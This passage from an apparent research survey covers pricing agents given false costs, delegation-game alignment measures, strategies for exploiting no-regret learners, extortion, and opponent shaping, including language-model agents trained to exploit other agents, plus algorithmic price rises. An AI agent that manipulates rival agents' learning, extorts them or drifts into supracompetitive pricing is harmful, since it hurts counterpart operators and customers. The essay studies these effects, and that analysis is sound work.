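If firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, the incentive reverses. Suppose the two petrol stations also run car washes. Each sells 34 washes a day, minus 2 for every euro it charges and plus 1 for every euro its rival charges. A wash costs 1 euro to provide. If both owners report this cost truthfully, both agents charge 12 euros and each owner earns 242 euros a day. In Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium, both agents treat the cost as 2.50 euros, so they charge 13 euros and each owner earns 252 euros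 a day.

An owner who exaggerates its cost alone also gains, but only about 1 euro a day, while the other gains about 9. When one agent charges more, the other's best response is to charge more as well. By contrast, each wholesaler's agent sold less when the other sold more. So whether customers benefit from misreporting depends on how the agents compete. Every owner enters a false cost that raises its own profit, but drivers get cheaper petrol from the wholesalers and more expensive car washes from the stations.

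Evidence for the theory from real companies is weak. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested a model of this kind against data on managers' pay and did not confirm its predictions. Fershtman and Judd show that in quantity competition the distortion vanishes as the number of firms grows. The theory may fit software agents better than managers, because an owner can set an agent's objective directly, without negotiating pay.

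### Separating alignment from cooperation

An agent that works with a false cost is misaligned in the usual sense, yet it can earn its owner more than a faithful agent would. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a framework for describing such cases. A delegation game has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for their principals, here the operators. Control fails when an agent does not act on its principal's preferences, and cooperation fails when the agents do not work well together. Either can fail because of the agents' preferences or their capabilities, so the framework has four measures, each from 0 to 1.

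| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | How close an agent comes to its best response to the others |
| **Cooperation** | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another's | How much of the welfare lost in the worst equilibrium the agents recover together |

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each car, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion lowers that value by 3 for each car if both take the motorway, and by 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one had taken the beach road, they would have averaged 4. When the passengers' preferences match the cars', control is perfect and the whole loss comes from a failure to cooperate. If one passenger prefers the beach road for its scenery,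 control has failed as well.

Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much welfare the principals lose on average. If every principal's payoffs are on the same scale as its agent's, it has this form:

loss ≤ misalignment term + loss from individual mistakes + (1 − C)(w* − w₀)

Here C is the agents' collective capability, w* is the highest average payoff they could reach and w₀ is the average in their worst Nash equilibrium. The misalignment term is zero when every agent has its principal's preferences. For the cars, w* is 4 and w₀ is 3, so if the agents are faithful and make no mistakes, their passengers lose at most 1 − C.

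Misalignment raises this limit, but it does not necessarily raise the loss. In the car wash example, misaligned agents make both owners richer, because the false costs produce the restraint that the agents would otherwise have to achieve by cooperating. Sourbut and colleagues do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, but when principals do respond, an operator may have good reason to prefer an agent that scores below 1 on alignment.

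This makes it harder to tell whether an agent serves its operator. An auditor who found wholesaler 1's agent using a cost of 3/8 could not tell from the software whether the owner had made a mistake or a shrewd choice. Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment is much easier to estimate from data than capability, but their method requires observing the principals' own payoffs, which private operators have little reason to disclose.

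### What an operator has to know

Wholesaler 1 can find the report of 3/8 only if it knows how price depends on output, what cost its rival has reported and how the rival's agent will react. The rival's exact report matters little, though. If wholesaler 1 reports 3/8 because it expects a truthful rival, and the rival reports 2/5, wholesaler 1 earns 0.0199 instead of the 0.0200 it could have earned. As long as both firms stay in the market, wholesaler 1 earns more by understating its cost somewhat, whatever positive cost the rival reports.

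The kind of competition the agents are in matters more. The wholesalers gain by understating their costs, and the car washes gain by overstating theirs. A car wash owner who reported a cost of zero against a truthful rival would earn 240 euros a day instead of 242.

For the misreport to raise profit, the rival also has to respond. If wholesaler 2's output stays at 1/6, a report of 3/8 reduces wholesaler 1's profit by 14%, whereas it raises profit by 12.5% if the rival adjusts fully. With only these two possibilities, the misreport is worth making if the chance of adjustment is above about 53%. The rival's owner can protect itself by fixing its output in advance. Fershtman and Judd note that a competitor cannot influence a manager whose contract specifies a quantity. But a fixed quantity also prevents the manager, or the agent, from reacting when demand changes. An agent that learns slowly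 gives its owner some of the same protection, because a misreport may lose money until the agent has adapted. Pricing tests by Bichler and colleagues showed that some learners settle very slowly.

How much an operator must know about the rival's algorithm depends on the game. In the wholesalers' market, each pair of reports has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, so the average play of all no-regret agents approaches it. In any game with more than one, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the average play of some no-regret agents never settles and swings back and forth between two equilibria. The algorithm can also matter in the second-price auction. Earlier work that Kolumbus and Nisan cite found that agents do learn to bid their true values there if all of them first bid at random for long enough. An advertiser who exaggerated its value to such an agent could pay more for an item than it was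 worth to the advertiser.

Owners who know none of this could still try different reports and keep the ones that raise their profits. Suppose the wholesalers start by reporting truthfully, then take turns choosing their best report. Wholesaler 1 reports 0.375, wholesaler 2 reports 0.406, and wholesaler 1 then changes to 0.398, close to the equilibrium of 0.4. Each change raises the profit of the owner who makes it, but both owners end up with a profit of about 1/50, down from 1/36.

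## What a strategic operator can take from a rival that learns

An owner who enters false costs still leaves the daily decisions to a learning agent. The owner could instead give its agent a plan designed around how the rival's agent learns. Deng and colleagues worked out how much such a plan can earn when two players repeat the same game many times. The strategist knows both sides' payoffs and plans ahead, while the learner runs a no-regret algorithm.

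### Leading a learner

Suppose station A buys petrol from a supplier. Each day A's agent decides whether to measure the delivery, and the supplier's agent decides whether to deliver the full amount. A's payoff is listed first.

| | Supplier delivers in full | Supplier delivers short |
|---|---|---|
| **A measures** | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **A doesn't measure** | 4, 3 | 0, 4 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, because A gains from measuring only if the supplier delivers short, and the supplier gains from delivering short only if A doesn't measure. In the only Nash equilibrium, A measures a quarter of the time and the supplier delivers short a third of the time. A's average payoff is then 2.67 and the supplier's is 3.

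Now suppose A's owner fixes the rate of measuring at 26%. A short delivery then earns the supplier an average of 2.96, against 3 for a full one, so each short delivery adds 0.04 to the supplier's regret. A no-regret learner's average regret goes to zero, so the share of short deliveries must also go to zero, and A's average approaches 3.74. A's Stackelberg value is 3.75, which it would get by measuring exactly a quarter of the time if the supplier broke the resulting tie by delivering in full.

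Deng and colleagues prove that a strategist can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. Their proof tilts the best commitment slightly, as A's owner did, so that the response the strategist wants is strictly the best one for the learner. They assume that the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats. The strategist needs to know the learner's payoffs well enough to find the right commitment, but not which no-regret algorithm the learner uses, so private training is less of an obstacle than it might seem.

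A larger tilt gives a faster result. Suppose the supplier's average regret has fallen to 0.01. If A measures 26% of deliveries, up to a quarter of all deliveries could still be short. If A measures 30%, at most 5% can be short, because each short delivery lowers the supplier's payoff by 0.2. However, the higher rate also reduces A's long-run average payoff from 3.74 to 3.70.

The supplier earns 3 a day both in equilibrium and when A leads, so one side can get its Stackelberg payoff without harming the other. A's gain here comes from ending short deliveries, which hurt A more than they helped the supplier. In other games the rival loses, as wholesaler 2 did when wholesaler 1 understated its costs. When one car wash overstated its costs, both owners gained and drivers paid more.

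### When the strategist can get no more

Deng and colleagues also identify three conditions, any one of which stops the strategist from averaging more than its Stackelberg value, V, in the long run. Their proofs compare what the strategist did with a commitment it could have made.

The first condition is that the game is constant-sum, meaning the two payoffs always add up to the same total. A no-regret learner earns at least as much as it would have earned by always playing the best single reply to the strategist's overall mix of actions. The strategist gets the rest, so it does no better than if it had committed to that mix and the learner had replied optimally, and no commitment earns more than V.

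In other games, it is enough that the learner has no swap regret to keep A's average from going much above V. If the supplier has no swap regret, then on the days it delivered in full, doing so was close to its best reply to A's mix of measuring and not measuring on those days. A could have committed to that mix, so A earned at most about V on those days. The same argument applies to the days with short deliveries, so the limit holds for A's overall average.

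The limit also holds if the learner has only two actions, because a two-action learner with no external regret has no swap regret either. The supplier could have changed its choices in three ways: always delivering in full, always delivering short, or swapping the two. The gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from the other two changes, so if neither of those would have helped, swapping wouldn't have helped either. A therefore can't beat 3.75, whichever no-regret algorithm the supplier uses.

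### Exploiting a long memory

With three actions, the strategist can sometimes do better. Many popular algorithms, including multiplicative weights and Exp3, are mean-based. They keep a running total of what each action would have earned if the learner had played it in every round so far, and they rarely choose an action whose total is well below the highest. Deng and colleagues give the following game, in which the strategist chooses the row and the strategist's payoff is listed first. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

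| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner that expects Bottom prefers Middle. Right is a best response only if the strategist plays Top at least half the time, and the strategist then averages at most 0. The strategist also gets 0 if the learner plays Left, and −2 if it plays Middle. The strategist's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

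Suppose instead that the strategist plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner's running totals are:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

Left is ahead for the first 550 rounds, and the strategist earns nothing. Right then takes the lead, and the strategist earns 2 a round for the remaining 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 a round over the whole game. In those last 450 rounds, Middle would have earned the learner 1 a round, while Right earns it 0. But the strategist's early play means Middle would have lost 500 in the first half, so its total catches up only at the very end.

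These figures assume that the learner always picks the action with the highest total. Real mean-based algorithms switch more gradually, but Deng and colleagues show that the same plan works against all of them and that its average approaches 1 as the game gets longer and the small payoff shrinks.

The learner earns 50 in the first half, loses 50 in the next 50 rounds and then earns nothing, for a total of 0. Its external regret is zero, because no single action would have earned more than 0. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Yet the manipulation lowers its payoff only a little, if at all. If the strategist had instead made one of the commitments that earn the strategist V, the learner would have averaged between 0 and 0.1 per round.

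Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why the plan fails against a learner with no swap regret. Such a learner in effect keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played each action. When it starts to play Right, its record for Right is empty, so Middle looks better almost at once. The learner soon moves to Middle, and the strategist then loses 2 a round.

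A learner can lose much more in a sale. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Mark Braverman and colleagues about a seller that deals repeatedly with a mean-based buyer whose value for the item varies. Suppose the item is worth 2 or 3 euros to the buyer, with equal probability. A seller that commits to one price does best to charge 2 euros, which leaves the buyer an average gain of 50 cents. The seller can instead take almost all of the item's average value of 2.50 euros by manipulating the buyer's learning.

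Exp3 did well for customers in the tests by Bichler and colleagues, but those tests ran it only against other learning algorithms, none of which was designed to exploit its memory.

It is harder to say how much a strategist can gain in an arbitrary game. Deng and colleagues model the strategist as steering the learner's totals from round to round, but leave open how to compute the best way to do this. Brown and colleagues compute the most a strategist could get from any no-regret learner. In one game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, this is 1.6 a round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1.33. Reaching that maximum can require a specially built learner, because mean-based algorithms hardly ever play an action that is always worse than another.

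### Safe for one operator, unstable for two

Having no swap regret seems a sensible requirement for any operator that fears manipulation. Brown and colleagues ask whether two operators would both keep to it. In their meta-game, each operator commits to an algorithm for the whole repeated game, and a pair of algorithms is stable if neither operator could raise its long-run average payoff by switching.

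Against a learner with no swap regret, an operator's best deviation is a Stackelberg commitment, meaning a fixed strategy chosen in anticipation of the rival's best response. When both operators use such learners, play approaches a correlated equilibrium. The pair is therefore stable, with neither operator gaining by deviating, only if that equilibrium gives both operators their Stackelberg values.

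This fails in the delivery game, where two such learners average the Nash payoffs of 2.67 and 3. A's owner can raise its payoff to 3.74 by having its agent measure a fixed 26% of the time. If A's agent keeps learning, the supplier can raise its own payoff to about 3.33 by delivering short slightly less than a third of the time, because A's agent then learns not to measure.

Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), at least one side gains by abandoning no-swap-regret learning while the other keeps to it. "Almost every" means that the result holds with probability 1 after small random amounts are added to the payoffs of any game. In almost every game, each side has a single best commitment, to which the other side replies with a single action. A correlated equilibrium that gave both sides their Stackelberg values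 would have to match both of these outcomes, so neither side would randomise and the result would be a pure Nash equilibrium. The exceptions include zero-sum games such as matching pennies, where committing earns no more than the Nash equilibrium.

A pure equilibrium doesn't guarantee stability either. In chicken, each station's Stackelberg value is 4, but no outcome gives 4 to both. Two learners with no swap regret are stable in the prisoner's dilemma, where neither station gains by committing.

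So an algorithm that is safe for one operator need not be a stable choice for both. Pairing a strategist with a learner is more stable. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Knowledge Power?* that any learner with no swap regret is in equilibrium with a strategist that leads it, because the strategist can't get more than V and the learner already responds well to a steady opponent. But the operators may disagree about who should lead. If both commit in the delivery game, with A measuring about a quarter of the time and the supplier delivering short about a third of the time, they get 2.67 and 3 again.

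### When protection costs both sides

Protection against manipulation can also rule out a deal that would benefit both operators. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) gives this example. The learner chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first. The extra 0.1 in the second row again stands for a small amount.

| | Opponent plays R | Opponent plays S |
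|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Y** | 7.1, 0 | 2.1, 1 |
| **Z** | 7, 3 | 1, 0 |

A learner with no swap regret always prefers Y to Z, because Y gives it a slightly higher payoff. The opponent would then get nothing from playing R, so it plays S. The learner replies with X, and they get payoffs of 3 and 1.

Suppose the learner instead offers a schedule that alternates between Z with R and X with S. The learner averages 5 and the opponent 2. If the opponent departs from the schedule, the learner switches permanently to a no-swap-regret algorithm. The learner has no external regret, because the best single action against an equal mix of R and S is Y, which averages only 4.6. It has a little swap regret because it forgoes a gain of 0.1 every time it plays Z, but forgoing that gain makes R worthwhile for the opponent.

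Arunachaleswaran and colleagues apply this idea to a learner that doesn't know its opponent's payoffs but can assign probabilities to several possibilities. They show how to compute the best no-regret algorithm efficiently. The algorithm offers a schedule suited to each possible opponent, with no-swap-regret learning as the fallback. Without the no-regret requirement, the learner may earn more, but the best algorithm is much harder to find.

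Their model assumes that the opponent knows the learner's algorithm and replies optimally. When training is private, the opponent doesn't know the algorithm. An opponent that doesn't know about the offer has no reason to try R, so the payoffs stay at 3 and 1.

### What the strategist has to find out

A strategist that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can try to infer them. In a method Brown and colleagues describe, the strategist holds one mix of actions until the learner settles on a reply, then tries another. This can be very slow against a mean-based learner, because each test has to outweigh the learner's memory of the earlier ones. If every test had to last as long as all the previous ones together, and the first took five minutes, 20 tests would take about five years.

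Brown and colleagues construct games in which the time a strategist needs to learn about its rival's payoffs grows exponentially with the number of actions the strategist has if the rival is one particular mean-based learner, but only polynomially if the rival is any learner with no swap regret. So a learner's long memory can make it easier to exploit for a rival that knows its payoffs well, while making those payoffs harder to discover for a rival that doesn't.

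The learner in these results doesn't try to hide anything, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study two operators that both choose their algorithms strategically. One knows the game exactly and the other has only partial information. There is always an equilibrium of the meta-game in which the informed operator gets its Stackelberg value. In some cases, the less informed operator can't get its own Stackelberg value in any equilibrium, even if its information is almost perfect.

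In the simplest version of the example, the operators are equally likely to be in either of two games, and only one operator knows which. The uninformed operator's payoffs are the same in both, so it can't tell from its results which game it is in. If it knew, it could lead the informed operator to outcomes worth 1 to itself in the first game and 2 in the second, an average of 1.5. But the outcome worth 2 leaves the informed operator with only 0.1. The informed operator could get close to 1 in the second game by behaving as it would in the first, so it has no reason to reveal which game they are in.

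The uninformed operator may not benefit even if it works out which game it is in. In a variant of the example, it works this out in one equilibrium, but no equilibrium gives it the full benchmark. It could reach the benchmark if it learned the game from an outside source whose accuracy improved over time, because its rival could not control what it learned from that source.

When neither operator starts with full knowledge, the one with better initial information may lose its advantage. One operator may be able to work out the game from its payoffs after a single round, while the other learns nothing from its own.

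### How long the protection takes

Hartline calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, a strategist can beat its own Stackelberg value by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero. Algorithms with no swap regret are not manipulable when both sides' payoffs are fixed and known. But the strategist may do well for a long time before this guarantee takes effect.

In Hartline's example, the learner's mistakes cost it little and earn the strategist a lot. Suppose each mistake costs the learner 1 cent and earns the strategist 1 euro, and the strategist's Stackelberg value is 0. An average swap regret of half a cent then allows the strategist to earn 50 cents a round. For an algorithm with two actions, set up for payoffs of up to 1 euro, the standard bound that Hartline gives on swap regret falls to half a cent only after about 220,000 rounds, or two years if the agents act every five minutes.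 The learner may improve faster, but its operator has no guarantee that it will.

A strategist that simply leads may also need many rounds to get close to V. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that, against the best-known kind of no-swap-regret learner, the bound on the strategist's average shortfall from V shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds.

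The protection is also weaker when the learner's payoffs depend on private information that changes, such as a station's daily wholesale cost. Hartline notes that no swap regret is not enough to prevent manipulation in that case. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite work showing that a stronger condition, no polytope swap regret, limits the strategist to its Stackelberg value. Private, changing costs are normal in the markets where operators use pricing agents, so an owner there can't rely on a promise of "no swap regret" alone.

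## Agents trained to steer other agents' learning

So far, the strategist's plan has been calculated from the payoffs, but an operator can also train an agent to find such a plan by trial and error. This is opponent shaping, which means acting to influence how another agent learns. Researchers have mostly studied it in the prisoner's dilemma, where a strategist facing a no-regret learner can't average more than 1 a day in the long run. Some trained agents have earned almost 4 a day there because their opponents weren't no-regret learners.

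### Extortion with a fixed policy

Extortion is a strategy that makes cooperation the other player's best response while the extorter keeps most of the gain. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player can do this with a fixed policy that remembers only the previous round.

In the petrol stations' prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each station earns 3 if both hold their prices and 1 if both undercut. Suppose A's agent chooses as follows.

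| Yesterday | A's chance of holding today | Change from yesterday | A's payoff above 1 | B's payoff above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both held | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only A held | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 3 |
| Only B held | 0.3 | +0.3 | 3 | −1 |
| Both undercut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts yesterday's choice as 1 if A held and 0 if it undercut. In every row, the change is one twentieth of A's payoff above 1 minus three times B's payoff above 1. A's rate of holding can't rise or fall forever, so over a long period the changes average out to zero. That leaves only one possible relation between the two average payoffs, whatever B does:

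average for A − 1 = 3 × (average for B − 1)

The general form is s_A − P = χ(s_B − P), where P is the payoff when both defect and χ is the extortion factor. Press and Dyson derived it by setting a determinant to zero, so they call these zero-determinant strategies.

If B always undercuts, both stations earn 1. If B holds on a random half of the days, A averages 2.2 and B 1.4. If B always holds, A averages 3.4 and B 1.8. B therefore does best by always holding, although A then takes three quarters of the gain. A longer memory doesn't help B. A higher extortion factor would bring A's best average closer to 3.67, but B's would fall towards 1, leaving B almost no reason to hold.

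B can refuse by undercutting, which costs A more than it costs B. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing helps B only if A's owner notices and offers better terms. If A's policy is fixed and nobody is watching, B loses money by refusing.

A no-regret learner that compares single prices wouldn't give in to extortion, because undercutting is its best reply to either price A sets. Extortion works on learners that compare whole policies by their long-run results, because they can discover that A holds its price more often when they hold theirs. In Press and Dyson's simulations, learners that improved their policies in small steps all ended up cooperating fully with an extorter.

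### Looking one learning step ahead

Press and Dyson designed their extorter by hand. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues gave agents a rule, LOLA, for learning to influence each other. They compared LOLA with naive learning, in which an agent treats its counterpart as a fixed part of the world.

Let θ_A and θ_B be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V_A and V_B their expected long-run payoffs. A naive learner changes θ_A to raise V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise its payoff after the counterpart's next learning step:

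V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), where Δθ_B = η ∂V_B/∂θ_B

Here η is the size of the counterpart's steps. The direction of the step depends on θ_A, so A can influence it.

When the two wholesalers each sell 1/6, neither gains from a small change in output if the other's output stays the same, so naive learners stop there. A LOLA agent for wholesaler 1 keeps increasing its output, because its rival will then sell less at its next step. If the rival reaches its best response in one step, wholesaler 1 settles at 1/4, the same output as when it alone understated its costs. If each of the rival's steps covers only a fifth of the distance to its best response, wholesaler 1 settles at about 0.18, because LOLA ignores the later steps.

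Foerster and colleagues used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 a round. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, usually by learning tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, which was still better than the naive learner would have done against another naive learner.

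Private training is a serious obstacle to LOLA, because its basic form needs the other agent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from behaviour, in a game where agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, but only about 60% were when they had to estimate them. Naive learners collected coins regardless of colour.

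### Shaping without the rival's learning rule

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that doesn't require knowing how the counterpart learns. It treats a whole series of games as one long task. Before each game the shaping agent chooses a policy, and after the game the counterpart updates its own. The shaping agent tries to maximise its total payoff over the series, so it can learn by ordinary trial and error which policies lead the counterpart to update in ways that raise that total. It could still see the counterpart's current policy in the simplest games, but only past play in the coin game.

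With the same payoffs as in the LOLA tests, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The learner would have got at least −2 by always defecting, so a fixed extortion policy could not have kept its average that low once it had adapted. M-FOS instead changed its own policy, playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated and then alternating between extortion and outright defection while the learner was still adjusting. Against a counterpart that always played a best response to its next policy, M-FOS played a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion.

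LOLA agents were also vulnerable. Foerster and colleagues had found no gain from looking one level further ahead against LOLA, but Lu and colleagues report average scores of −0.73 for M-FOS and −2.09 for LOLA when they trained M-FOS with the better of two methods. With the other method, both sides averaged about −1.

Two agents that each try to steer the other's learning can both end up with heavy losses. In Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, a head-on crash costs each player 100. A LOLA agent tends to drive straight early on to teach its counterpart to swerve, and two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −86. Two M-FOS agents averaged about zero, but they had trained with each other, on a schedule that began with naive learners and gradually replaced them.

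### Language models that shape each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether language models can do the same. Its method, ShapeLLM, used two copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which chose each move by writing a single letter. One copy, the naive learner, read the rules and the last round's moves, and updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, also read a running count of past outcomes over five successive games and updated only after the fifth, so it could learn how its play in one game changed the naive learner's behaviour in the next.

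After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table shows the average payoffs per round, across five training runs with a shaper and five or ten runs without one.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

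The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the petrol stations' game, so the shaper's 3.96 exceeds the 3.67 limit for a fixed extorter whose victim responds well. The shaper defected almost every time while the counterpart kept cooperating and earned a tenth of what it could have secured by always defecting. In matching pennies, the counterpart lost nearly every round, though it could have broken even by tossing a coin. These results therefore reflect the counterpart's poor learning as well as the shaper's skill. The counterpart's owner could limit such losses by switching it to a safe policy whenever its average payoff fell below what that policy guarantees. Milder extortion would not trigger the switch, because a victim that earns 1.8 still does better than the 1 it could secure.

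When two naive learners played chicken, one always ended up yielding, but which one varied between runs. The shaper made its counterpart yield every time. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt a stag, but a player that hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hares is safer and gives a player 3 if it does so alone or 1 if both do. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares. With a shaper, every pair hunted stags, so both operators gained.

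Whether the counterpart gains also depends on the reward the shaper's owner gives it during training. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained another shaper for the prisoner's dilemma, rewarding it with 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. Both sides then cooperated, and the counterpart averaged 2.86. Under the real payoffs, the shaper's owner would have earned about 3, three times what two naive learners get but less than the 3.96 from exploitation. A selfish owner would therefore choose the exploitative version if it expected to meet such a weak learner.

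Counterparts lost heavily to the shaper whether they began by cooperating about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Extra information was not enough by itself, since a naive learner that could read the counts from the current game still ended in mutual defection. But Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each counterpart and adjusted its training settings to the game and the opponent. An operator in a real market would rarely get so many attempts against the same rival.

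### When both sides extort

If both petrol stations used the fixed extortion policy from the table above, they would sooner or later both undercut on the same day. From then on, neither would ever hold, so each would earn 1. Extorters that keep learning can do better. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how in three steps, using agents that take account of how others learn.

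1. Such an agent learns to extort a naive learner, even if it starts out always defecting. Extortion pays better than mutual defection, so the agent has a reason to start cooperating some of the time.
2. Two extorters then meet. Each rewards the other for cooperating, so each one's learning moves it towards more cooperation, and the unfair demands disappear.
3. A population that contains both kinds of learner supplies both pressures at once. The naive learners make permanent defection unprofitable, and the other extorters make extortion unprofitable.

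In their experiments, mixed populations learned to cooperate, but populations without naive learners stayed in mutual defection. An agent in such a population never sees others respond quickly to its behaviour, so it never learns that rewarding cooperation works. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) had reached the related conclusion that extortion can't be the final outcome in evolving populations but can help cooperation get started.

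The explanation also shows why two LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few learning steps ahead but do badly when they look many steps ahead. With the longer lookahead, each agent plans for a naive learner that no longer resembles its real counterpart, so each keeps trying to extort the other. Mutual extortion therefore leads to cooperation only if each side also responds to the rival it actually faces.

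Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks that had to infer from past play what kind of counterpart they faced. These agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. In a more complex game, two players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Agents trained with the new method got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, yet the naive learners earned more than they did against agents trained with older methods.

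This gives the station owners a way out of the price war. Drivers would see two stations that each learned, without any agreement, to stop undercutting the other. Pricing agents trained against rivals that undercut a high price may face a similar mix of pressures.

### Adapting without retraining

In all these experiments, the exploited learner updated its weights between games. Many deployed agents have fixed weights but can still adapt to what they have seen during an interaction (in-context learning), as a language model does when it responds to the text so far. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* whether in-context learning leaves an agent open to the same influence.

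The agents were small recurrent networks, not language models, trained on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against fixed policies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, without being told which kind it faced. To do well against such varied opponents, it had to identify each opponent's policy and adapt to it during the game.

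Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, under two different training algorithms and across ten runs. They ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed policies from training. The same happened when the agents were told at the start of each game whether they faced another learner or a specific fixed policy. In both cases, an agent no longer needed to work out its counterpart's policy during play, so it had less reason to adapt, and its counterpart had less to gain from influencing it.

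To isolate the weakness, Weis and colleagues trained an agent against the fixed policies alone and then froze its weights. A new agent that trained only against this frozen one learned to extort it. In their game, each agent scored 1 when both cooperated and 0 when both defected. The extorter scored about 1.25 under one training algorithm and about 0.9 under the other. In the second case it scored more than the frozen agent, but less than it would have from steady mutual cooperation.

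When two such extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, as the three-step account predicts. Under one of the algorithms, however, some pairs later returned to mutual defection. Extortion therefore seems able to lead to cooperation, but not reliably, even in this simple game.

### What carries over to deployed agents

If an agent's weights stay fixed, a rival can't change them during a negotiation or a price war. ShapeLLM's method works only if the developer later retrains the agent on records of its interactions. Foerster and colleagues gave the example of self-driving cars, whose makers might periodically update the policy using data from the whole fleet. A single rival would probably have little influence on such an update. Meulemans and colleagues note that the effect of one action on a learner's update shrinks in proportion to the number of games in the batch.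 Their method compensates by adding the effects across all those games, but in their experiments the learner played against the shaping agent in every game.

An agent with fixed weights can still be exploited if it adapts within a game. The frozen agent in Weis and colleagues' test was vulnerable for this reason, and operators often want agents that adapt. But the extorter needed a great deal of practice against that agent. Private training would normally prevent such practice, unless the rival's agent runs on a model that anyone can buy access to. An operator could then rehearse against its own copy, using a guess at the rival's instructions.

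The tests provide little evidence of how severe the problem would be in practice. Agents now in use run on far larger models than Gemma 2 2B, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether size makes a model harder to exploit or better at exploiting others. Their games also had two moves and known payoffs. A real seller chooses among many prices, faces changing demand and may have several rivals, so it is harder to tell whether a rival is responding to the seller's own behaviour. But real agents can also talk to each other, which gives them more ways to influence one another.

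The hopeful result is even harder to apply to competing operators' agents, because the agents that learned to cooperate had trained with one another. An operator could privately train its agent against varied simulated rivals, but these experiments don't show that two agents trained separately in this way would cooperate.

Fixed weights can also protect an agent if they hold the right policy. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe "unbending" policies, against which an extorter earns most by offering an even split. Suppose B's agent always holds after both stations held, and holds half the time after it alone held, 70% of the time after it alone undercut and 20% of the time after both undercut. By the same reasoning as for A's extortion policy, this enforces:

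3 − average for B = 2 × (3 − average for A)

Whenever A earns less than 3, B falls short of 3 by twice as much as A does. A can't earn more than 3 with any strategy, because B would then earn more than 3 as well, and the two stations can never average more than 6 combined. If A demands three times B's gain over 1, A earns 2.2 and B earns 1.4. If A demands twice B's gain, it earns 2.33. If A accepts an even split, both earn 3.

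People seem to resist similarly. Chen and Fu cite experiments in which human players often refused to cooperate fully with extorters, even though refusing lowered their own payoffs. An agent with a fixed policy can keep resisting for longer, but its owner has to accept the losses if the rival never learns. Against a station that undercuts every day, B's unbending agent earns about 0.71, when it would earn 1 by undercutting too.

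## Price rises that no one agreed to

If the owners of two stations each tell their agent just to maximise profit, the agents may stop undercutting each other and charge customers more than competition would allow, even though no one intended it.

In the earlier car wash example, two stations set prices for a single day. In the Nash equilibrium of this one-shot game, each charges 12 euros and earns 242 euros. Any price above that equilibrium is called supracompetitive. A single owner of both stations would charge 17.50 euros and earn 272 euros at each. That would harm customers, who would pay 46% more per wash and buy a quarter fewer washes.

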